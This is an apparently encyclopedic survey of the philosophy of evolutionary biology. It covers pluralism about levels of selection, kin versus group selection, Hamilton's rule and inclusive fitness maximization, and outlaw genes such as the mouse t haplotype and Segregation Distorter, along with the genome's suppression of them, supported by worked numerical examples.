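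In both games, the pair's total rises with each helper (2, 5, 6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0, 9, 18 for the cyclists), and the helper in a mixed pair gets the smaller share. Both games therefore meet Sober and Wilson's definition of altruism. Yet if pairs form at random, the cooperators die out and the shoe-buyers take over. This is because, whoever the partner is, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma does better by defecting (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), while a cyclist does better by buying the shoes (9 instead of 5, or 4 instead of 0).

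### Does equal prediction mean equal causes?

Pluralists argue, roughly, that the two descriptions translate into each other without loss, so no observation of how the types change in frequency can support one over the other. They conclude that neither is the uniquely correct account of what happened.

The last step doesn't follow from translation alone. With a good thermometer, one can calculate the reading from the room's temperature or the temperature from the reading, and the two formulas contain the same information. But heating the room raises the reading, while holding a match to the thermometer doesn't heat the room. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith avoid this mistake by explicitly leaving aside whether group selection is a causal force.

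A better argument, though, applies to their model. Suppose α and β give the number of offspring an individual would have in each kind of group, not only the numbers biologists observed. Then they cover what would happen if someone moved an individual to another group. Because π and φ are calculated from α and β, the group description has the same implications. For example, if a cooperator replaces one of two defectors, both descriptions imply that the pair's total offspring rises from 2 to 5 and that the remaining defector has all five.

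Waters (1991), in *Tempered Realism about the Force of Selection*, holds that the causes of a single selection process can be correctly described at different levels. He accepts that selection is a real force, but rejects the assumption that there is always one correct account of which forces are operating and at which level. Writing with Kitcher and Sterelny in 1990, he had called asking about the real unit of selection "an exercise in muddled metaphysics". He also rejects the requirement that a cause must help in some circumstances and harm in none, which is close to the test that Sober and Lewontin used to deny that selection acts on the sickle-cell allele. He seems right to reject it, because penicillin causes recovery from infections even though it can kill an allergic patient.

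In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lloyd extends her complaint that genic accounts take their content from higher-level ones, saying that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith assume from the outset all the information they need about higher-level causes. She is right, because α and β are defined by the make-up of the group. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to have found a rival set of causes at the level of genes. But if the genic and higher-level descriptions name the same causes, that is a reason to accept both, which is all a modest pluralist wants.

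Kerr and Godfrey-Smith read Sober and Wilson as saying that the individualist description of altruism predicts correctly but does not explain. Sober and Wilson replied that they had never claimed individual-level statements always miss the causes, and that someone who thinks in terms of several levels can also use α and β. In *Natural Selection and Multilevel Selection as Causal Theories* (2024), Sober still presents multilevel selection as a theory about causes. This limited realism is compatible with translating between the individualist and multilevel descriptions, because the parameters of either one show whether groups matter. For example, α and β stay the same for fast and slow zebras whatever the herd contains, but for altruists and their neighbours they change with every altruist added.

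Okasha is also more of a realist than a pluralist. He argued in 2016 that two methods that give the same change in gene frequencies are formally equivalent, but not necessarily equally good accounts of the causes. He allows for exceptions. When cells first began to stay together after dividing, there may have been no fact about whether a clump was a group of organisms or a single organism, and therefore no fact about the level at which selection acted.

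Translating an individualist description into a multilevel one also requires a population with groups. Godfrey-Smith (2006) argues in *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions* that altruism can evolve in populations that have neighbours but no groups, and that a multilevel description does not properly fit them. In a long row of plants, for example, each plant might affect only the plants on either side. If we divide the row into pairs, the pairs' totals depend on whether we start from the first plant or the second, although the plants are the same. An individualist description does not depend on how we divide the row.

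In *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection*, Bourrat defends realism by proposing that genuine levels are those with functional units. The cells of a body plausibly form such a unit, but a hundred zebras that happen to graze in the same valley do not. This leaves open how much the parts must depend on one another. According to Krupp, some authors find group selection only where the members' effects do more than add up, while others, including Okasha, Sober and Wilson, see little reason to exclude effects that simply add up. The stricter rule would exclude the two groups of altruists, because each altruist provides the same benefit however many others there are. Yet a selfish individual who moved from the group with 20 altruists to the one with 80 would have about three more offspring.

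### Are kin selection and group selection the same thing?

Kin selection explains altruism by the tendency of altruists to help others who carry the same alleles. In the two-group example, altruists have a larger proportion of altruistic companions than selfish individuals do, and the difference, about 0.35, measures relatedness. Altruism spreads there because relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost, and the Price equation gives the same result. If someone mixed the groups evenly, relatedness and the difference between groups would both nearly disappear. Both measure how far altruists are concentrated among other altruists, so in this example kin selection and group selection are two ways of calculating the same outcome.

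Biologists including Stuart West, Claire El Mouden and Andy Gardner hold that this equivalence is general. Lloyd denies it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing largely on Wade's work. She points out that kin selection models usually make different assumptions from group selection models about how a population is divided up, so biologists can check which assumptions fit. She also says that group selection experiments work so well mainly because one animal's genes affect the traits of others, as a violent hen's genes affect her cage-mates' egg-laying. The supposedly equivalent models, she says, do not show this. These are good reasons to reject particular kin selection models but weaker reasons to reject the equivalence itself, because a kin selection model could include the same population structure and effects of neighbours, and would then make the same predictions.

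Using both descriptions can also correct mistakes, such as the idea that cheaters always threaten to destroy cooperation. Wade and Felix Breden found that in their model a rare cheater spreads only if the condition that lets a rare altruist spread is reversed. Cheaters therefore cannot take over as long as relatedness and the benefits of altruism stay high enough for altruism to get started. This is because groups with cheaters do worse than groups without them, even though a cheater does better than the altruists in its own group.

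### A test for disputes about levels

Some disputes about levels are about causes, and others are only about how to describe them. One can often tell which by asking what each side expects from an intervention, a change to one part of the situation that leaves the rest alone. If both sides expect the same result from every intervention, they differ only in description. If they expect different results, they disagree about the causes, and translating one description into the other cannot resolve that.

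| Dispute | Intervention | Expected results |
|---|---|---|
| Does selection act on the sickle-cell allele or on genotypes? | Eliminate malaria | The same: S declines |
| Is cooperation in pairs due to individual or group selection? | Pair cooperators only with each other | The same: cooperation spreads |
| Do fast zebras survive because of their own speed or their herd's? | Move a slow zebra into a fast herd | Different: it escapes more often only if the herd matters |
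| Does a musk ox bull stand his ground for his own safety or for the herd's? | Let him meet wolves alone | Different: he should still stand his ground only if it is for his own safety |

The musk ox test is less direct than the zebra test because it shows only how the bull behaves now. A habit that evolved for the sake of the herd might persist when he is alone.

People can agree on the effects of the interventions and still disagree about words. In soft selection, for example, everyone might agree that a weak competitor would do better in a weaker group and that all groups have the same output. Whether to call this group selection is a matter of convention, so they could still disagree about it.

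If genic monism means that the make-up of a group or a genotype has no effect on which alleles spread, moving altruists between groups would refute it. It could instead mean only that biologists can always describe such effects as effects on alleles. No intervention would count against that claim, but none would count against describing the effects at the level of organisms or groups either.

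## Inclusive fitness as the quantity organisms are selected to maximize

In 1964 Hamilton argued that an allele that causes its carriers to leave fewer offspring can still spread by leading them to help relatives, who are likely to carry copies of it. He also concluded that natural selection should make organisms behave as if they were trying to maximize a quantity he called inclusive fitness. Paternotte (2020) describes this as probably the most widely believed claim about maximization in evolutionary theory. Biologists have argued about it since at least 1978.

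### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton's rule states that selection favours an allele for helping if

*rb* > *c*.

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result, and *r* is the relatedness between them. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins.

Suppose a rare allele leads a bird to give up one chick so that her full sister can raise three more. The lost chick would have had a 50% chance of inheriting the allele, so the allele loses half a copy on average. The sister has a 50% chance of carrying the allele, and if she does, she passes it to half of her chicks on average. Her three extra chicks therefore carry 3 × ½ × ½ = 0.75 copies on average, so the allele gains more copies than it loses. Hamilton's rule gives the same result, since ½ × 3 is greater than 1. If the sister could raise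 only 1.5 extra chicks, they would carry 0.375 copies on average, and the allele would decline.

When an allele is common, even strangers often share it, so sharing it is not enough to make individuals related. *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) therefore defines relatedness as the probability that an altruist's partner is also an altruist, minus the probability that a selfish individual's partner is one. If 60% of a population are altruists, these probabilities might be 80% and 30%, which gives a relatedness of 0.5. The relatedness of 0.35 in the two groups of altruists was such a difference, and it did not require the altruists to belong to the same family.

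In their simplest model, the frequency *p* of altruists changes in one generation by

Δ*p* = (*rb* − *c*) *p*(1 − *p*) / *w̄*,

where *w̄* is average fitness. This has the same form as the formula for the spread of dark moths, with *rb* − *c* in place of the moth's fitness advantage.

### Counting each offspring once

Inclusive fitness expresses this reasoning as a property of an individual. Hamilton began with the number of adult offspring an individual has, which he said must be "first stripped and then augmented". Stripping removes the effects of other individuals' help and harm. Augmenting adds the individual's own effects on the offspring numbers of others, each multiplied by the individual's relatedness to the one affected.

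If the offspring an organism owes to others' help were not stripped from its inclusive fitness, they would be counted twice. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, illustrate this with altruism among full siblings. An altruist gives up *c* offspring, and her siblings gain *b* between them. Because her siblings are likely to be altruists too, she also gains ½*b* from their help. Crediting her with both the help she receives and half of the help she gives yields ½*b* + ½*b* − *c*, so altruism would seem to spread whenever *b* is greater than *c*. The correct figure is ½*b* − *c*. If *b* is 1.5 and *c* is 1, the faulty count gives a gain of 0.5 instead of a loss of 0.25.

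An alternative measure, neighbour-modulated fitness, counts all of an individual's own offspring, including those due to help from others, and ignores the individual's effects on others. In the sibling example, it also gives altruists an average advantage of ½*b* − *c*, so the two measures give the same answer about which allele spreads.

An individual has more control over its inclusive fitness than over its neighbour-modulated fitness, which includes the effects of help it receives. A bird cannot make her siblings carry the altruism allele, so she cannot choose how much they help her. Her inclusive fitness consists of effects she causes herself. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* counts this as the main conceptual advantage of inclusive fitness, because an organism could hardly look designed to maximize something it cannot influence.

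### Selected genes and designed organisms

In Hamilton's theory, selection makes alleles more or less common, and organisms come to look designed to maximize their inclusive fitness. Dawkins accepted this division between genes and organisms when he defined inclusive fitness as the property that an organism will appear to maximize "when what is really being maximized is gene survival" (quoted in Fromhage and Jennions, *The Strategic Reference Gene*, 2018). So a biologist can hold that selection acts through the success of alleles and still treat the organism as the maximizer.

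This works only if different genes favour the same behaviour. They usually do, because a full sister has the same 50% chance of sharing any rare allele on most chromosomes, so help that benefits one such allele usually benefits the others too. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, point out that treating an organism as an agent assumes this unity of purpose, and that some genes break it.

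Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, value the theory largely because field biologists can use it to make predictions without knowing genotypes. An animal should value a relative's offspring at *r* times its own. For example, a cub should leave a piece of meat for its full sibling if eating it would add more than twice as much to the sibling's expected number of offspring as to its own.

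### Does selection raise inclusive fitness?

It is easy to run together three claims about inclusive fitness:

1. Hamilton's rule predicts whether an allele will spread.
2. Selection raises the average inclusive fitness of the population.
3. Organisms come to behave as if they were maximizing their inclusive fitness.

The second claim has the least general support. Hamilton derived it assuming weak selection, and it holds in simple cases where *r*, *b* and *c* stay the same. Even then, the average number of offspring may fall. Suppose unrelated individuals meet in pairs. Each would have 10 offspring alone, but an altruist gives up one so that its partner has three more. When half the population are altruists, the average is 11 offspring. Selfishness then takes over, and the average falls to 10. Average inclusive fitness rises from 9.5 to 10, because an altruist with an unrelated partner has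 an inclusive fitness of 9, while a selfish individual has 10.

In more complicated cases, average fitness need not rise by any measure. P. A. P. Moran showed in 1964 that it can fall under selection when several genes affect a trait and sex reshuffles them. An individual's fitness also depends on what others do, which changes as the population evolves. Lehmann and Rousset (2019), in *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, add that in a population of limited size, average inclusive fitness at an evolutionary equilibrium is one.

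None of this refutes the third claim. Each tree in a forest may be at its best height given the height of its neighbours, even though every tree would do better if they were all shorter.

### Grafen's link between genes and a maximizing individual

In *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, Grafen (2006) tried to prove the third claim by connecting population genetics to an optimization program, which describes a decision-maker with a set of possible strategies and a quantity to maximize.

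He starts from the Price equation, which relates an allele's change in frequency to the covariance between carrying it and having offspring. He writes each individual's number of offspring as a sum of effects, some caused by the individual and some by others. He then regroups the effects by who causes them instead of who receives them, and weights them by relatedness. With the right values for relatedness, the remainder is negligible, and the allele's expected change depends on the covariance between carrying it and inclusive fitness.

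Four results follow, which link the state of the population to what selection does.

| If... | then... |
|---|---|
| every individual maximizes its inclusive fitness | selection changes no gene frequencies, and no possible mutant would spread |
| all individuals do equally well, but could do better | selection changes nothing yet, but some possible mutant would spread |
| some individuals do better than others | selection changes gene frequencies, in the direction of higher inclusive fitness |
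| selection changes nothing and no possible mutant would spread | every individual maximizes its inclusive fitness |

An example of the second case is a population in which no organisms help others, although helping would increase their inclusive fitness. The fourth result is the most important because it derives a conclusion about how organisms behave from a condition about genes.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Social effects must be additive, meaning that an act changes the recipient's number of offspring by the same amount whatever else happens to the recipient. They must depend only on the actor, not on how well the recipient can use the help. All individuals must face the same problems on average, and the effects of a behaviour must not depend on how common it is. The result covers only genes that have the same pattern of inheritance and the same values of relatedness.

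Grafen acknowledges that additivity is "not in general a realistic assumption". In one of his examples, sisters in a species of social insect found nests together. A mother can have two daughters of her own or help her sister have four instead of two. Full sisters in these insects have a relatedness of 0.75. Counted in daughters, helping seems worse, because she gives up 2 and gains only 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. But suppose four daughters together have a 60% chance of founding a nest and two have only a 10% chance, so the third and fourth daughters add more than the first two. Counted in nests, she gives up 0.1 and gains 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, so she should help.

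Lehmann and Rousset object that Grafen's assumptions exclude most of what people mean by social interaction, since under them what one individual does never changes the value of what another does. Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, interprets Grafen as holding that organisms really have goals, with fitness as the ultimate one, and argues that evolutionary biology cannot establish this. The four results do not depend on whether organisms have goals. They concern which strategies persist, so they could apply equally to an animal that weighs up its options and to a moth whose wings have a fixed colour.

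### The dispute of 2010

In 2010 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the entomologist E. O. Wilson questioned the value of inclusive fitness theory in an article in *Nature*. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, recounts that Wilson had once been one of the theory's main proponents, and that 137 biologists signed one of the replies criticizing the article. The signatures show how much research relied on the theory, but not that it was right.

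According to Levin and Grafen, the critics wanted biologists to track gene frequencies directly, with a separate model for each situation. Defenders pointed to the theory's long record of successful predictions in the field and the laboratory. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because a theory can be a good source of hypotheses without being true in every mathematical model.

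The mathematical argument came to centre on additivity. In 2013 Benjamin Allen, Nowak and Wilson observed that every argument for the third claim assumes additivity. Okasha and Martens report that the three concluded that evolution need not maximize inclusive fitness or anything else.

Okasha and Martens examined this with a model in which individuals meet in pairs. An altruist loses *c* to give its partner *b*, and if both are altruists, each also gets *d*, which is negative if they get in each other's way. With *r* = 0.5, *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *d* = −2, *rb* − *c* is 0.5, so altruism should spread by the simple rule. But a rare altruist meets another altruist half the time and then gains nothing overall (3 − 1 − 2 = 0). The rest of the time it loses 1. It averages −0.5, compared with 0 for selfish individuals, so altruism dies out.

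The third claim fails here too. Once everyone is selfish, any individual could raise its inclusive fitness by helping, because it would lose 1 and its partner's gain of 3 would count for 1.5. Yet selection has eliminated the individuals that help.

### Can a different rule or goal fix this?

Hamilton's rule can still hold if *b* and *c* are redefined. Let *C* be the average amount by which being an altruist lowers an individual's fitness with its partner's type held fixed, and let *B* be the average amount by which having an altruistic partner raises it with the individual's own type held fixed. Biologists estimate both by regression, which contextual analysis also uses. Altruism then spreads exactly when *rB* > *C*, whether or not the effects are additive.

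In the example, *B* is 2.33 and *C* is 1.67 when altruists are rare, so *rB* − *C* is −0.5. When half the population are altruists, *B* and *C* are both 2, and *rB* − *C* is −1. The rule now correctly implies that altruism declines. This case shows why Birch and Okasha (2015) stress distinguishing the various versions of Hamilton's rule. Predictions from the simple version, which uses fixed costs and benefits, can be wrong. The regression version is always right, but only because its costs and benefits are calculated from the fitnesses it is supposed to explain.

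The regression version doesn't support the third claim either. As Okasha and Martens point out, *B* and *C* change with the frequency of altruists, so an organism whose goal was defined by them would have a different goal whenever gene frequencies changed. *Inclusive Fitness and Game Theory* shows that any symmetric game can be rewritten as an additive one, but this has the same limitation, because the payoffs then depend on how common each strategy is.

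Okasha and Martens did find a fixed goal that works in their model. An individual's score for an action is the payoff it would expect if its partner took the same action with probability *r* and otherwise did what the partner actually does. In a selfish population, helping scores ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −0.5 and not helping scores 0, so a maximizer would not help, which matches the outcome of selection. So some quantity can be maximized where inclusive fitness is not, although they leave open whether the result extends to more complicated models.

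Levin and Grafen reply that this score is neighbour-modulated fitness under another name. An animal that maximized it would act as if its choice could change its partner's choice, which it cannot.

### Why the approximation often works

Altruism failed in the example because relatives with the same allele always helped at the same time. Levin and Grafen argue that real behaviour is usually more flexible. Suppose a new allele makes its carriers help on only one occasion in a hundred. Two relatives who share it will rarely help on the same occasion, so their help will rarely interfere. Nearly every act lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the fitness of a partner with a relatedness of 0.5 by 3, so this allele spreads where the allele for constant helping could not.

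With the same numbers, alleles that make helping slightly more likely keep spreading until each individual helps on one occasion in six. Two players would also help at this rate if each maximized its own payoff plus half of its partner's. Whether organisms evolve to maximize inclusive fitness can therefore depend on which mutations are available.

Lehmann and Rousset reached a similar conclusion with a much more general model, which includes different classes of individual, such as queens and workers. If selection is weak and no mutant can invade, each individual appears to maximize its own inclusive fitness, given that the others do the same. When selection is strong, the kinds of group that an allele's carriers live in depend on what earlier carriers did, and no individual controls that. Selection then maximizes a quantity that is a property of the allele's average carrier. *There is no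 fitness but fitness, and the lineage is its bearer* likewise treats inclusive fitness as ordinary fitness averaged over the members of a gene lineage.

Lehmann and Rousset defend the assumption of weak selection by noting that Newtonian mechanics is also an approximation, yet was good enough to land people on the Moon. But engineers can calculate the error in Newton's equations, while biologists seldom have the genetic data to do the same for inclusive fitness. Levin and Grafen argue that the error is usually small because most populations are near equilibrium, where most variation in behaviour is not genetic. They concede that biologists use maximization as a working hypothesis for testing ideas about behaviour, and can rarely test whether organisms maximize inclusive fitness.

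Field measurements of *rb* − *c* do little to test the theory. A 2014 review by Andrew Bourke found only a weak tendency for it to be positive. Lehmann and Rousset reply that it should be close to zero in a population near equilibrium, where selection has already favoured helping for as long as it raised inclusive fitness. They recommend measuring *rb* instead, which shows how much helping relatives matters even at equilibrium. Their reply is reasonable, but it means a value near zero is not strong evidence for or against the theory.

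Counting offspring directly would not avoid the problem. An altruist has fewer offspring because it helps, while the recipients have more. To find out whether the altruism allele is spreading, a biologist would have to know which recipients carry it.

### Folk inclusive fitness

Fromhage and Jennions think organisms maximize something like inclusive fitness, but Hamilton defined it wrongly. Their version counts all of an individual's own offspring, including those produced with others' help, and adds the individual's effects on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. They call it folk inclusive fitness because textbooks often mistakenly define inclusive fitness this way.

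The argument for folk inclusive fitness uses an imaginary "reference gene", which is rare, follows the normal rules of inheritance and almost never affects its carrier. Such a gene benefits from whatever benefits the majority of the organism's other genes. An organism that maximizes its folk inclusive fitness also maximizes the number of copies of this gene that it causes to exist. Because the gene so rarely has an effect, relatives who share it almost never act on it at the same time, which avoids the problem of altruists interfering with each other.

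Their main complaint is that Hamilton's definition excludes too many of an animal's own offspring. Suppose animals pair up, one breeds and the other helps, and the breeder can raise two young only with this help. Excluding all offspring due to help leaves the breeder with none, while the helper is credited with 2*r*. Helping would then be better than breeding, which is absurd.

Wild and West answer that Hamilton never meant to remove all social effects. On their reading, inclusive fitness excludes only the effects of neighbours who differ from the population average, and includes the normal social conditions that everyone faces. A breeder who switched to helping would lose 2 and gain 2*r*, so breeding is better unless the two are genetically identical. They also object that folk inclusive fitness counts the same help twice.

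Double counting is a serious error when one compares altruists with selfish individuals, because altruists tend to receive more help, but it is harmless when one compares two options open to the same individual. In the sibling example, an altruist who stopped helping would still receive ½*b* from her siblings, so that amount cancels out and the effect of her helping is ½*b* − *c*, the correct value. Fromhage and Jennions recommend the second comparison. Wild and West show that, in a model of animals leaving their birthplace, it reduces to ordinary inclusive fitness, and they see this as a reason not to use the folk version.

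In such cases, the two sides predict the same behaviour and disagree mainly about which total to call the organism's goal. Wild and West exclude unusual help from relatives because the individual does not control it. Fromhage and Jennions include it because an animal must still put resources into reproduction to turn help into offspring, so it has some influence over all its offspring. Both definitions require most of the genome to benefit from the same behaviour, and a gene that spreads by lowering the organism's inclusive fitness is an exception to both.

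## Outlaw genes and their suppression by the rest of the genome

A gene can spread even though it lowers the inclusive fitness of its carriers, if it gets into more than its share of their offspring. A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that raises its own transmission without benefiting the organism, and may harm it. An outlaw gene is one that selection favours even though it harms the other genes in the same organism. Many selfish genetic elements are outlaws, but a stretch of DNA that copies itself into a harmless spot on a chromosome is not, because it harms no other gene.

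Outlaws are unusual because meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, is normally fair, passing each of an animal's two alleles to half of its offspring. An allele can then leave more copies only if its carriers, or relatives who share it, have more offspring, which helps the alleles at other places in the genome just as much. Likewise, a circuit in a neural network could be an outlaw only if it could gain in training at the expense of the rest of the network. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, add that these elements need sex and outbreeding to spread. In an asexual species, a harmful element stays in the lineage where it arose, and lineages without it out-reproduce that one.

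### How outlaws spread

The *t* allele of house mice is a block of many genes, called the *t* haplotype, that covers about a third of a chromosome. A male with one copy makes equal numbers of *t* sperm and ordinary sperm. Several genes in the block impair the swimming of both kinds, but another gene in the block makes a protein that stays inside the *t* sperm and partly restores their swimming. The ordinary sperm thrash about without moving forward, according to *Bypassing Mendel's First Law*. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reports that 90% to 100% of such a male's offspring inherit the *t* haplotype. Females with one copy pass it to the usual half of their offspring.

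Depending on the variant, an embryo that inherits two copies of the haplotype either dies before birth or, if male, grows up sterile. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* found that litters shrank from seven pups to four when both parents carried the haplotype.

Segregation Distorter (*SD*), a group of linked genes in fruit flies, kills rival sperm. *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter* (Edvalson, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its main component as a shortened duplicate of an ordinary gene. The duplicate kills sperm that contain many copies of a repeated DNA sequence called *Responder*. Chromosomes with *SD* have few copies of this sequence, so the sperm that carry them survive, and a male can pass *SD* to all his offspring. When Edvalson and colleagues deleted the duplicate from one such chromosome, its transmission fell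 to 54%. Biologists still do not know exactly how the sperm die.

A homing element copies itself onto the partner chromosome. It codes for an enzyme that cuts the partner at a particular sequence, and the cell repairs the cut using the element as a template, so a cell with one copy ends up with two. If this works in 90% of the cells that give rise to sperm, 95% of the sperm will carry the element. Geneticists build synthetic versions, hoping to control mosquitoes and other pests. The copying depends on a close match between the two chromosomes. *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026) describes an experiment on one mosquito species in which a 9% difference in the sequences around the cut roughly halved this kind of repair.

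Transposons move or copy themselves to new places in the genome. Most insertions seem to do little harm, but some disrupt important genes, and Ågren and Clark note that transposons have caused cancer and haemophilia in people. Transposons make up 30% to 80% of the genome in many animals and plants. The Norway spruce has about as many genes as thale cress, a small weed, but transposons have made its genome around 100 times larger.

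Some conflicts arise because genes take different routes into the next generation. Plants usually inherit their mitochondria only through the seed parent, so pollen doesn't pass on mitochondrial genes. If a mitochondrial mutation stops a plant from making pollen, and the plant uses the saved resources to make 10% more seeds, the mutation leaves 10% more copies. A gene in the cell's nucleus leaves 45% fewer copies in the same plant, because it normally spreads about equally through seeds and pollen.

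Other genes are imprinted, meaning that they behave differently depending on which parent they came from. Mouse embryos use only their father's copy of *Igf2*, a gene that promotes growth, and only their mother's copy of *Igf2r*, whose product binds the *Igf2* protein and slows growth. Embryos are unusually small without a working *Igf2* and unusually large without a working *Igf2r*, but normal in size if they lack both.

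The biologist David Haig explains such patterns by relatedness. If a mother later has young by another male, each has a 50% chance of sharing an allele that the embryo got from her, but almost no chance of sharing a rare allele that it got from its father. Taking more food from the mother therefore does more harm to the embryo's maternal alleles than to its paternal ones. The conflict is over how much the embryo should grow, and neither gene gets into more than half of the offspring. Ågren and Clark caution that imprinting can also evolve for other reasons.

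### An allele that gains while organisms lose

A simple model shows how much harm an outlaw can do. Suppose animals with one copy of an allele pass it to a fraction *k* of their eggs and sperm, and embryos with two copies die. Let *q* be the allele's frequency among eggs and sperm. If mating is random, a fraction *q*² of embryos have two copies and die, while 2*q*(1 − *q*) have one copy. Every surviving copy of the allele is therefore in an animal with just one, and the frequency in the next generation is

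*q*′ = 2*q*(1 − *q*)*k* / (1 − *q*²) = 2*kq* / (1 + *q*).

The frequency of a rare allele multiplies by almost 2*k* each generation. It stops rising when 1 + *q* equals 2*k*, so it settles at *q* = 2*k* − 1. With *k* = 0.9, an allele that starts at 1% spreads as follows.

| Generation | Frequency of the allele | Embryos that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99.99% |
| 5 | 15% | 98% |
| 10 | 66% | 57% |
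| Equilibrium | 80% | 36% |

Without the driving allele, every embryo in this model would survive. At equilibrium, four fifths of the allele's copies die with the embryos that contain them, but each surviving copy reaches 90% of its carrier's eggs and sperm instead of half, so the allele leaves 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 copies for each copy it had. The ordinary allele never kills an embryo, but its partner is usually the driving allele, in which case it reaches only 10% of eggs and sperm, so it also leaves 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 copies. The frequencies of the two alleles therefore stop changing, and embryos continue to die in every generation.

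This is the lethal case of a model that Veller (2022) uses in *Mendel's First Law*. The model assumes that the allele drives in both sexes, but the *t* haplotype drives only in males. If carrier males pass it to 90% of their sperm and carrier females to half of their eggs, the same reasoning gives a milder result, in which a fifth of embryos die and two thirds of adults are carriers. That is still a higher share of carriers than in nature, which Presgraves and colleagues put at between 0% and about 30% of a population. Larracuente and colleagues report that earlier models of the *t* haplotype also disagreed sharply with measurements, and that a new model with more ecological detail fits the measurements better.

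### The parliament of genes

In *Adaptation and Diversity* (1971), the biologist Egbert Leigh explained why outlaws do not do more damage. An outlaw harms most of the organism's other genes, and there are so many of them that a mutation suppressing the outlaw is likely to arise among them and spread. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament whose majority combines against any member that "pursues its selfish advantage at the expense of the common interest" (a later wording, quoted by Veller). The comparison is figurative, because each suppressor has to spread by leaving more copies than alternative versions of the same gene.

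In the model population at equilibrium, a parent with one copy of the driving allele passes it to 90% of its eggs or sperm. Four fifths of those meet another copy and produce an embryo that dies, so only 28% of the parent's embryos survive. If the parent also has a new allele, on a different chromosome, that makes meiosis fair again, only half of its eggs or sperm carry the driving allele, and 60% of its embryos survive. Half of the surviving embryos inherit the new allele whether or not it has this effect, so it leaves more than twice as many surviving copies by ending the drive.

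*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) models outlaws that gain by distorting a trait of the organism. In some flies, for example, a gene on the X chromosome kills sperm that carry a Y, so males that carry the gene have mostly daughters. This helps genes on the X but harms most other genes because, by Fisher's argument, sons leave more offspring than daughters when males are scarce. Leigh called the minority of genes that benefit from a distortion the "cabal" and the rest the "commonwealth".

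In Scott and West's basic model, a parent with one copy of the distorter passes it to a fraction (1 + *t*)/2 of its offspring, where *t* now stands for the strength of the bias. The distortion lowers the fitness of every carrier by *c*<sub>trait</sub>, and suppressing it costs *c*<sub>sup</sub>. They found that

- the distorter spreads if *c*<sub>trait</sub> < *t*(1 − *c*<sub>trait</sub>)
- a suppressor then spreads if *c*<sub>sup</sub> < *c*<sub>trait</sub>.

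Suppose *t* is 0.5, so a parent with one copy of the distorter passes it to 75% of its offspring. Suppose also that distortion reduces a carrier's fitness by 20% and suppression reduces it by 5%. Since 0.2 is less than 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the distorter spreads to the whole population. An individual with the suppressor then has a fitness of 0.95 where others have 0.8, so the suppressor initially increases by 19% per generation. Once the suppressor is common, the distorter has little transmission advantage left, but suppression still lowers its carriers' fitness, so the distorter disappears.

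These results assume a large, randomly mating population and a suppressor that arises readily by mutation. The suppressor must also be dominant, be inherited independently of the distorter, act only when the distorter is present, and reduce fitness by the same amount however strong the distortion is. Scott and West found similar results for a suppressor that is always active, except that the distorter can then remain in the population without effect. The model leaves out *SD* and transposons, which can spread without changing the organism's traits.

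A weak distorter escapes suppression if it harms the organism less than a suppressor would. But selection among distorters often favours stronger ones. In one of Scott and West's simulations, a distorter of strength *x* has a transmission bias of *x* and reduces the organism's fitness by *x*/2, while suppression reduces it by 0.1. Suppressors fail to spread against distorters weaker than 0.2. However, a slightly stronger distorter always replaces a weaker one under these assumptions, so the distortion grows until suppressors can spread.

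Scott and West also asked what happens over long periods in which new distorters and suppressors keep arising. If the cabal is a fraction θ of the genome, and distorters and suppressors arise at rates ρ<sub>D</sub> and ρ<sub>S</sub> per gene, then

average distortion ≈ strength of distorters × θρ<sub>D</sub> / [(1 − θ)ρ<sub>S</sub>].

They estimate that θ is about 0.04 for the genes in a woman that would benefit from her having more daughters. If the two rates are equal, the average distortion is then about 4% of its full strength. Genome size makes no difference, because a larger genome produces more distorters and suppressors in the same proportion.

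### Suppressors in nature

One of the best-understood suppressors is in the fly *Drosophila simulans*. A gene on its X chromosome called *Dox* disrupts sperm that carry a Y, so more than 80% of affected males' offspring are daughters. Biologists rarely see this in nature because *Nmy*, a gene on a non-sex chromosome, silences *Dox*. *Nmy* is a modified copy of *Dox* and works by producing small RNA molecules that match the *Dox* sequence. Scott and West think this kind of silencing puts very little burden on the organism, as their argument requires.

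They also cite experiments in which laboratory populations of two fly species evolved suppression when an X-linked driver was present. Crosses between species give further evidence, because a hybrid can inherit a distorter without its suppressor. Some crosses between fly species produce skewed sex ratios that neither species normally shows. Many plants with mitochondrial genes for male sterility also have nuclear genes that restore their pollen. *Host-transposable element coexistence* describes how small RNAs repress transposons in the ovaries of fruit flies.

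*SD* is a good test of Leigh's general idea, although Scott and West's model does not cover it. It is surprisingly rare for such a strong driver, at less than 10% in each wild population. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, tested 90 strains of fruit flies from North Carolina. All but two seemed to have enough copies of *Responder* to be vulnerable, so a lack of targets cannot explain why *SD* is rare. But more than half of the strains had suppressors. One suppressor raised the average number of offspring of males with *SD* from 104 to 225, which would help the suppressor spread wherever *SD* is present.

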